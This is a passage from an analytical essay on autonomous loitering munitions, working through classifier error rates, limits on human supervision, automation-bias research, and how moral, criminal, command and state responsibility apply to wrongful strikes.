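Suppose a reconnaissance drone has just filmed five armoured vehicles parked in a wood at the edge of the farmland. The commander reduces the munition's search area from 40 square kilometres to 4 and its search time from three hours to half an hour. If the number of civilian vehicles the munition encounters is proportional to area multiplied by time, searching a tenth of the area for a sixth of the time reduces that number to a sixtieth, from 980 to about 16.

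The software is unchanged and the classifier still flags 2% of civilian vehicles by mistake, but the expected number of false flags falls from 19.6 to about 0.33. It also still recognises 95% of military vehicles, which gives an expected 4.75 correct flags for the five in the wood. About 94% of flags are then correct (4.75 out of 5.08), compared with 49% in the original search.

Most of that improvement comes from the reconnaissance film. If the commander had picked 4 square kilometres at random and the armour were spread as evenly as the traffic, the munition would encounter a sixtieth of the military vehicles as well as a sixtieth of the traffic. It would make far fewer mistakes, but only because it would rarely find anything, and 49% of its flags would still be correct. A small search area makes a strike more likely to be right only when someone has good reason to think the enemy is inside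 it.

That information can go out of date before the munition arrives. If the column has driven away, every flag is false. Assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent, a munition that encounters *n* civilian vehicles and no military ones has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of raising at least one false flag.

| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected false flags | Chance of a strike on a civilian vehicle if the armour has left |
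|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² for 3 hours | 980 | 19.6 | Almost 100% |
| 4 km² for 3 hours | 98 | 2.0 | 86% |
| 4 km² for 30 minutes | 16 | 0.33 | 28% |

The time limit matters most here. If the tanks are still in the wood, the munition will probably find one quickly, and the remaining time is irrelevant. If they have left, the munition can keep searching for three hours, and the longer it searches, the more likely it is to mistake a tractor for a tank.

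Real traffic is also uneven. If the main road runs past the wood and carries half of the district's civilian vehicles, the munition would encounter about 82 of them in half an hour, and only 74% of its flags would be correct. The commander therefore needs a count for the place she has chosen rather than an average for the whole district.

Controlling the surroundings can work as well as shrinking the search. If a night curfew removed 90% of civilian traffic, about 91% of the flags would be correct over the full 40 square kilometres and three hours. But the vehicles still on the road may include ambulances, and the commander can't impose a curfew in enemy territory. Warning civilians to leave could make things worse for a while by filling the roads with cars.

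A cap on engagements, by contrast, reduces the expected number of wrong strikes without making each strike more likely to be right. Suppose the commander has a launcher with six munitions, all searching the original area. Without a cap, she should expect about three of the six strikes to hit civilian vehicles. With a cap of one, the single strike still has about a one-in-two chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The cap also gives her a chance to check the result before she authorises another strike, so it is more useful if somebody can see what the first munition hit.

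### Where supervision fails

These calculations still matter when a human supervises the weapon. An operator who recognises a tractor can abort the dive, but only if there is enough time. If the munition takes 20 seconds to dive and cannot pull out during the last five, the operator has 15 seconds to notice the flag, study a small moving picture, decide and press a button.

If checking a flag takes all of those 15 seconds, an operator can easily manage one munition, which on the original farmland produces a flag about every 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Ten munitions together produce one about every 28 seconds. Flags don't arrive at regular intervals, so about a third would appear while the operator was still checking another, and he would reach those too late. With 20 munitions he would reach about half too late, but he would still count as being "on the loop" for all 20.

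Jamming can cut the operator off from a munition, so designers must decide what it does once it loses contact. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a munition that disarms itself, but one that carries on does so unsupervised, which is more dangerous for everyone in the area. Armies that expect heavy jamming have an obvious reason to choose munitions that carry on, though commanders can also write instructions in advance for periods without contact.

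#### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system failed under human supervision three times in eleven days during the invasion of Iraq. In the first case, on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

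A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy was targeting him and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew received an order to bring their launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although the people who had activated it had not meant to attack anything.

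The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the incidents in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the army ran the system largely automatically and trained operators to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. The board compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with nine ballistic-missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Even if Patriot had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The munition over the farmland has the same problem on a smaller scale.

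The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new displays, software and training to support it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, doubted that putting a person at the console would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at monitoring a system that almost never needs them, and that useful supervision takes a level of expertise that routine drills don't produce.

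Two aircrew and one pilot died in these incidents, a small number compared with the total number of sorties. The cases show that supervisors can fail even when they are trained, present and trying to avoid hitting their own side. How often Patriot crews prevented a mistake can't be determined from these cases, because inquiries rarely examine crews that correctly hold fire.

#### Experiments on automation bias

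Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. In an *omission* error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a *commission* error, a person follows a machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that their other instruments were always correct. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

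Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. A message falsely reported an engine fire, with no other signs of one, and every pilot who saw it shut the engine down. Pilots had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

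The largest experiment in a security context is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded and how much testing it had received. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an operator trust it too much, although the experiment compared different people and did not test anyone before and after a course.

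These 9,000 people were members of the public at home, and nobody would die if they were wrong. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested people closer to the work, 124 Dutch police officers. The officers tended to follow an AI system's recommendation when it matched their own professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. This weakness differs from blind obedience, because an operator who expects to see tanks in the wood may check a flag carefully when it surprises him and accept it without checking when it doesn't.

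The way a system presents its output also affects the operator's decisions. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people match targets with the units best placed to attack them. Wrong advice hurt their accuracy more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. A result from so few people may not hold up, but it suggests that a munition's display should show the operator the vehicle and the evidence before labelling the vehicle a tank.

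Few published experiments have tested serving officers with the equipment they would use in war, so safety calculations can't assume that the 65% figure applies to them. The December 2025 draft calls for states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias as much as possible, but gives no examples of such measures.

### Earlier limits and late vetoes

If supervisors are this unreliable, limits set before launch may give people more influence than a veto during the attack. A post on the ICRC's law blog, which gives its author's views and not the organisation's, defends the general idea. Like Heller, its author thinks the decision to attack remains a human one, and he treats the weapon's software as a means of human control. In his view, meaningful control requires whatever combination of human and technical measures keeps the operation within the commander's intent and the law,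 whether or not that includes a person in or on the loop.

The farmland figures support part of this argument. Suppose an operator watches the original search, always has time to act and never aborts a correct dive. If he catches 80% of the false flags, 83% of the completed strikes hit military vehicles. If he accepts 65% of the false flags, as Skitka's students did, the figure is 60%. The smaller search over the wood reached 94% with nobody watching. An operator would have to catch 93% of the false flags on the original farmland to match that, with 15 seconds for each one.

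But the smaller search does so well only because the reconnaissance was right. If the tanks had left, the unsupervised munition would have a 28% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. An operator who caught 80% of false identifications would reduce that to about 6%. The veto is most valuable when the commander's information is wrong, which she can't know beforehand.

In *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina argues that human input during earlier phases cannot replace the user's control at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about a specific attack. She adds that armed forces may need to design and use these weapons at human speed, instead of speeding up decisions until no one can intervene.

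Her objection applies fully to the programmer, who has never heard of this farmland. It applies much less to the commander, who chose the wood because of a film she had just watched. The commander's limits are a form of control at the point of use, even though she set them before launch, but they become less so as time passes. After half an hour the place is still roughly as she knew it, but after three hours everything there may have moved.

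Limits on a weapon's search area and operating time fail for different reasons than supervision by an operator, which is a good argument for having both. Jamming or fatigue can keep an operator from intervening, but neither enlarges the search area or extends the time limit. An operator can also respond to changes that the limits don't account for, such as a convoy of refugees driving into the area, if the operator sees them.

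Norway's idea of reauthorisation would connect the two. Besides stopping after one engagement, the munition could stop every ten minutes unless someone checked the latest pictures and renewed its permission to attack. The commander's information would then never be more than ten minutes old. But the munition would be useless wherever the enemy could jam it for that long, and the armies most interested in autonomous weapons want to use them in those places.

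## Who is responsible for what a weapon does

Even a careful commander with an attentive operator will sometimes launch a munition that kills the wrong people. Who is responsible for those deaths depends partly on what "responsible" means. The philosopher Miller (2025) starts with causal responsibility, which requires only that something brought about the result. Both a volcano and a munition can be causally responsible for deaths, but it makes no sense to blame or punish either, because neither understands what it does or acts for moral reasons.

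### Four kinds of responsibility

A person is *morally responsible* for a wrongful death if they deserve blame for it. Devitt's conditions for blame are freedom, knowledge, ability and foresight, but ignorance is a poor excuse if the person could easily have found out. A commander who never asked for a munition's error rates can't defend herself by saying she didn't know them.

*Individual criminal liability* is harder to establish, because a prosecutor has to prove both a defined crime and the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone who does not want a result counts as intending it only if they know it will happen in the ordinary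 course of events, which the court has interpreted as requiring virtual certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less when it convicted a general for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, holding that recklessness, the conscious acceptance of a serious risk, could be enough.

This disagreement matters because people who use autonomous weapons are more likely to risk harming civilians than to target them. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the weapons' unpredictability reopens it. They add that the war crime of indiscriminate attacks has no international definition, and that neglecting precautions is not in itself an international crime.

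*Command responsibility*, in its strict legal sense, is a commander's criminal liability for failing to control her subordinates. She is liable if she had effective control over them, knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. It would cover a commander who let her operators keep using a munition to attack civilians, but not one whose munition made a mistake. Devitt uses the term more broadly, for the moral and legal responsibility of anyone who commands an autonomous system.

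*State responsibility* requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations, under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. What soldiers do on duty counts as the state's conduct even if they disobeyed orders. The state can be responsible even if nobody is guilty of a crime. It must then stop the breach and make reparation, usually by paying compensation. In 2022 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed, in a report quoted by Digital Watch, that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits involving these weapons.

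### Why naming someone is not enough

An army could order that the duty officer answers for every strike on her shift. She would then have what Miller calls institutional responsibility, which a person has because of their role. The army could demand an explanation from her, demote her or dismiss her. The order is useful because it settles who has to answer, but it can't give her the knowledge and power that blame requires. If she had no means of learning how the munition behaved and no way to stop it, she would not deserve blame for a farmer it killed.

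It would be different if the army appointed her before the strike and gave her the error rates, the authority to refuse launches and enough time to decide. If she then approved a search without reading the figures, she would have failed to do something she could have done. Miller argues that institutions can close some responsibility gaps this way, because a well-designed role gives people moral duties that nobody had before. But if the role doesn't include understanding and influence, the army has only chosen in advance whom to punish.

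*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but not enough authority to fulfil it. The paper adds that even full authority may not help. An operator who is allowed to overrule any decision, but has only the information the machine displays, will have little ground for overruling it.

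Governments sometimes recognise that responsibility depends on what people do. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly stressed that humans need a role in the use of force *to ensure* responsibility and accountability. This is weaker than the campaigners' claim that responsibility is impossible without meaningful human control.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows.

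1. It is fair to hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does only if that person could predict its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in use, in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control.
3. So there will be harms for which it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.
4. The machine cannot take their place, because it is not the sort of thing that can be responsible.

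Matthias thought that people would have to stop using such machines or live with the gap, and that they were not going to stop.

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates to hold responsible in the pilot's place and rejected each. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander sent it into battle but did not order or control this choice. He argued that the machine itself cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

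Sparrow then added the ethical premise that people may fight a war only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths they cause. He concluded that nobody should use the aircraft if nobody can answer for what it does. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to fully control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility themselves.

The argument is strongest for a machine like the one Sparrow imagined, which has its own reasons for what it does. The invented munition is much simpler. Its classifier doesn't learn in flight, and on the original farmland about half of its flags will be wrong. Matthias's second step is true of individual strikes, since the commander can't predict which vehicle the munition will hit, but false of the overall danger, which she can predict. Someone can be blamed for taking a risk if they could have foreseen the danger.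 A driver who goes through a red light with her eyes shut, for example, can be blamed even though she can't predict whom she will hit.

### Replies to the argument

Miller argues that leaders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that its effects would be unpredictable. He appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back from using a dangerous technology when they know too little about it to judge whether using it would be right. A commander who ignores this principle can't excuse the harm on the grounds that it was unexpected.

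Sparrow had considered a version of this reply, in which the officer accepts the risk as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will go astray. He thought the comparison fails once the machine really chooses its own targets, though it seems fair for the munition over the farmland. But the reply only covers risks that nobody should have taken. Suppose the commander sends the munition to the small wood where a drone has just filmed five tanks, and limits the search to half an hour. About 94% of the targets it flagged there would be correct, yet it still hits a car. If that risk was reasonable, she is responsible for taking it and may owe the family an explanation, but it is hard to find anyone who deserves blame for the death.

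The reply that responsibility can be shared addresses a different problem, which is that no single person seems to have done enough to be responsible. Miller defines a joint action as two or more people each doing their part in the belief that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others do. His example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm this from close-up pictures, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The analysts never touch the weapon, but they and the others kill the man together. Each is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death.

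Sharing responsibility doesn't divide it into ever smaller portions, so Miller's account is a good answer when a designer, an analyst and a commander all blame each other. Miller would also let courts hold a whole unit criminally liable for very bad outcomes, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. This liability would sometimes extend to people who only failed to stop or report the others.

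The account fits intended strikes better than mistaken ones. The analysts and the operator shared the aim of killing a bomber. If they had killed a farmer digging a ditch, his death would have been a result of their joint action but not its aim, so one would still have to ask who was careless. Designers are a harder case, because an engineer who finished the classifier two years earlier may share no aim with this commander beyond wanting the weapon to work. Bo and colleagues raise a legal version of the problem. With so many people involved, investigators may struggle to establish when and where a breach occurred, how one person's lapse connects with another's, and when a developer's work amounts to taking part in a crime.

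Victims may not need to identify a single culprit under the law, because the state must answer for what all its agents do together. This avoids most of the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people, and a state can afford to pay. But the state must still have broken a rule, and a civilian's death doesn't prove that it did. Many military lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not violated the law. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled when an unintended harmful incident amounts to a breach. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes closing this gap by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war. Few armed forces are likely to welcome that, and compensation doesn't satisfy people who want to know which officer made the decision.

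Others reply that war already has many such gaps in responsibility. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, no member of the crew faced a court martial, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. After the 2015 attack on the Afghan hospital, the American military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, saying that nobody had meant to strike a hospital. It disciplined nobody after the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

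These cases weaken Sparrow's premise, because anyone who thinks every wrongful death needs a culprit would have to give up most modern warfare. But they don't show that the gaps are harmless. All three outcomes angered many people, and in each case investigators could at least ask particular people why they believed what they did. An army that sends out thousands of munitions may create such cases far more often and leave investigators fewer people to ask.

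### Moral crumple zones

When it is unclear who is responsible for a harm, people sometimes blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

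One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts attribute the accident to operator error, although the designers had made the panel misleading.

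A later case is less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash, so she deserved some blame. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of its safety drivers. Vasquez was the only person or company convicted of a crime, although she had the least say over how the system worked.

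Armed forces have an obvious temptation to do the same. If a human approves every strike, there is always a human to blame, even if that person has 15 seconds to decide and is as prone to automation bias as anyone else. Some weapons can fire unless a supervisor overrides them. Miller sorts these by what the supervisor can actually do, to decide when the blame would be fair.

If the supervisors have enough time and information to judge each attack, they are responsible for each failure to override. If hundreds of aircraft attack at once, nobody can judge each shot, but an officer can still decide whether to let the defence start, and is responsible for that decision. In Miller's hardest case, there is a single attacker with civilians nearby, and the operator can press the button but has no time to judge reliably. Miller thinks it might sometimes be right to use a weapon even then, and he holds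 the commanders who jointly decided to deploy it responsible for the outcome. He also thinks states should prohibit weapons that no human can override. That would include the munition if it carries on after jamming cuts its radio link.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification model to measure how much a human contributes to what a human and a machine do together. It measures only causal responsibility, averaged over many decisions.

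They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Their general formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the whole system takes, such as engaging an object or leaving it alone. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, or how uncertain an observer would be about the action. The numerator is how uncertain the observer would be after learning the machine's measurements, analysis and selection. Since the model assumes no other source of variation, any remaining uncertainty comes from the human. The result ranges from 0, when the machine's outputs completely determine the action, to 1, when they have no bearing on it.

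For a weapon that classifies objects while a human makes the final choice, the formula becomes

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where X is the human's choice, Y is the machine's classification, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together.

In Douer and Meyer's example, one object in five is a target, and sparing a non-target is worth two-thirds as much as engaging a target. The human and the machine use different features of each object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. Each has a *sensitivity*, meaning how well it tells targets from other objects (technically, the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations). Suppose the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the human's is 1. A perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is, and combines its output with their own observation, would act as follows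 over 1,000 objects.

| | Human engages | Human holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Machine classifies as target | 178 | 15 |
| Machine classifies as non-target | 7 | 800 |

The human engages 185 of the 1,000 objects, so the uncertainty about the human's decisions, H(X), is 0.691 bits. The human goes against the machine's verdict only 22 times, so knowing the verdict reduces that uncertainty to 0.135 bits, which is H(X | Y). Dividing H(X | Y) by H(X) gives 0.195, so the human's share of the responsibility is just under 20%, even though the human makes the final decision every time.

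Douer and Meyer find that the human's share of responsibility stays below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. Because their model leaves out time pressure, the share is the same whether the human must approve each engagement or can only stop it. The share rises if the human and the designers have different priorities, because a human who distrusts the machine's priorities follows it less. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the human's and the designers' thresholds for engaging differ more than tenfold.

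The calculated share is useful to someone designing a weapon or writing a policy. If it is 3%, the operator has little influence on the outcome, and the designers should give that person better information or stop describing them as a safeguard. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator who contributes little may face unjustified legal liability and may also blame themselves.

The number is much less useful for deciding whether someone deserves blame, because it measures the operator's independence from the machine and not the quality of their judgement. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, since the machine's verdict would have no bearing on the result, but would hardly be exercising meaningful human control. An operator who carefully checked every verdict and found the machine right each time would have a share of zero.

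An average also can't show how responsible a person was in a particular case. In seven of the 1,000 cases above, the human attacks an object that the machine had classified as harmless. The human plainly caused those attacks, whatever the average share. Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an older one for single events, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. It defines responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person's action decisive. If an operator could have stopped a strike by pressing a button, no other change is needed, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1, or 100%. The same operator can have a 20% share by Douer and Meyer's measure.

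Neither figure reflects whether the operator had any reason to press the button. In the example, 47 of the 185 engagements hit non-targets, and in 44 of those the human had accepted a false alarm. Some of these mistakes may be excusable and others careless. The values used in the example also allow many wrong strikes, so if the non-targets are civilians, most of the fault may belong to whoever decided that sparing one was worth only two-thirds as much as hitting a target.

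### One wrong strike

Suppose the commander in the invented case sends her munition over the full 40 square kilometres for three hours, with an operator watching the video. Four minutes into the search, the munition flags a tractor towing a long metal boom. The operator has 15 seconds to abort the dive. The boom looks like a gun barrel on his small screen, and he does not abort. The munition kills the farmer and his daughter.

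The first page of the manual states that 98% of flags were correct in testing. An annex gives the error rates and mentions that half of the test vehicles were military. The reviewer approved the munition for "rural areas" with no condition about traffic. The commander had read the first page and had an estimate that 98% of the vehicles in the area were civilian.

| | What they knew | What they could have found out | What they could change |
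|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The error rates and the mix of test vehicles | How many flags would be wrong in ordinary traffic | The classifier, the manual, the time available to abort |
| Reviewer | The same figures, and the plan to use the munition in rural areas | The same | Whether to approve it, and on what conditions |
| Commander | The 98% score and the traffic estimate | That about half of the flags would be wrong | The area, the duration, whether to launch at all |
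| Operator | What the screen showed | Very little in 15 seconds | Whether to abort |
| State | What all its officials and soldiers knew | How the munition performed in earlier strikes | Purchasing, training, rules of engagement, compensation |

The operator caused the deaths in the sense that he could have prevented them, but he deserves little or no blame unless he saw something that should have made him doubt the flag. He would be the easiest person for the army to punish, because the recording shows him doing nothing.

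How much the commander is to blame depends on her training. If the army had taught her to combine error rates with traffic estimates, she had everything she needed and should have called off the search. If it had taught her that the score on the first page was what mattered, her mistake is much easier to forgive, and more of the blame falls on the reviewer and the designer. The reviewer should have noticed that a test with so many tanks revealed little about how the system would perform over farmland, and the designer put the flattering score first. In Miller's terms they would be jointly responsible, since each failed at a task the others relied on.

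A criminal conviction seems unlikely. All of them wanted the munition to hit a tank. Even if the commander had done the calculation and launched anyway, she would have accepted a roughly even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A court might call that reckless, but an even chance is far from virtual certainty. If she had launched six munitions over the same area, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one hitting a civilian vehicle would have been more than 98%. A prosecutor could then argue that she knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events, though the court would still have to decide whether that amounts to intentionally directing an attack at them. A test based on certainty therefore seems to make a commander a war criminal for doing six times what would not be a crime if done once, which would be an odd result.

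The state has the weakest defence, because its duty to take feasible precautions applies even if nobody intended to harm civilians. Its agents could have reduced the risk with little difficulty by setting a smaller search area, adding a condition at the review or writing a better manual. The farmer's family could have a good claim that the state broke the law, even if no court could convict anyone.

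### What states agreed about accountability

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 has the fullest wording on these questions. Under this draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about the weapons, throughout a weapon's life. States "must ensure individual accountability" in line with their obligations under humanitarian law, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. They must prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations and act on the findings.

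The provision on interfaces and training does the most to make it fair to hold operators and commanders responsible, because it would give them some of the knowledge a person must have to deserve blame. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the provision in March 2026. The duty to ensure individual accountability is riskier, because a government under pressure to name an individual after a wrong strike may well choose the operator, even if nobody in particular was at fault.

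In den Bosch weakened this part of the text in the last week of talks. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he had amended two paragraphs to reflect states' varying obligations, and had cut one of them to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters. He explained, according to another United Nations transcript, that the internal mechanisms in the text concern a state's own use of autonomous weapons, not incidents involving other states' weapons. A government whose citizens died in a foreign strike would therefore gain no new way to find out what happened.

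A United Nations transcript shows that Peru strongly supported the provisions on responsibility. No public dispute over them was nearly as great as the one over control. In den Bosch confirmed after the adoption that the agreed text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Before November's Review Conference, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the effort did not succeed.

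Investigators also need evidence, and Bo and colleagues think that autonomous weapons might help provide it, because software can log what it detected and what its users told it to do. But learned models are hard to interpret, and a loitering munition destroys itself along with any log on board. Unless it sends its records back by radio before it dives, investigators would have only the settings at launch and any footage from cameras elsewhere. An army that wanted to explain its mistakes could require designers to build weapons that transmit their records for storage, though jamming would sometimes block the transmission. The September text no longer includes a requirement that these weapons be traceable.

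## Frameworks that combine the three requirements

In the strike that killed the farmer and his daughter, the designer understood the classifier, the operator could have stopped the dive, and the commander was responsible for the launch. An army could truthfully say that humans had understanding, influence and responsibility, although no one person had all three. Scholars have proposed several ways to combine these requirements. They disagree about whether a person must be able to intervene while the weapon is searching, so a lost radio link, which prevents intervention, is a good test of their proposals.

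### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical account grew out of the debate about free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that moral responsibility for an action requires *guidance control* over it, which people can have even if everything they do has prior causes. A person has guidance control if the process that leads to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

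An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside may know that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, so her decisions don't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons well, but the process behind his decisions isn't his own. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin does own the process, because she chose it knowing it was random, and so she can't shift the blame for the result onto the coin.

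In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to cover the people and the machine together.

Their *tracking* condition requires that the whole system, including its operators and displays, demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The term comes from Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

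The commander in the invented case wants to hit armour and spare everyone else. The munition tracks that reason only if it doesn't attack unarmoured vehicles. No classifier avoids this error every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold, but they don't propose one.

Their other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may have lost control of herself by the time she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

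Tracing also places duties on people before anything goes wrong. A pilot who must rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will let him act as he ought to in an emergency, and its designers should make this easy to learn.

Tracking mainly concerns influence, while tracing requires one person to have both understanding and responsibility. Probably no one had both in the strike on the farmer, where the designer understood the error rates but the commander expected to answer for the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same pattern, in which programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders overestimate it, and call it a responsibility gap. An army could close the gap by training commanders, without improving the classifier.

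Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control something from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Requiring a commander to assess a weapon doesn't ensure that she is able to. She would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can operate within the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could take it over.

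They also accept that control doesn't make an attack right. If a commander knows that a weapon can't operate within the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, she meets both conditions and is plainly culpable.

This has an odd result for the munition, about half of whose flags over the farmland would be wrong. It is outside the control of a commander who wants to spare civilians, because it doesn't respond to her reasons, but under the control of one who doesn't care whom it hits. That makes sense if the aim is to identify who deserves blame. But a ban on weapons outside meaningful human control, in this sense, would stop only the conscientious commander, and states would still need the ordinary law of war to stop the ruthless one.

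### Three jobs for a human

The lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini propose a stricter framework in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour limits on military robots. They start from three familiar objections to autonomous weapons: that the weapons would break the law of war, leave nobody accountable and violate human dignity. From each objection they derive a role that a human must keep.

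As *fail-safe actor*, a person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As *accountability attractor*, a person stays close enough to the decision for a court to hold them responsible. As *moral agency enactor*, a person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

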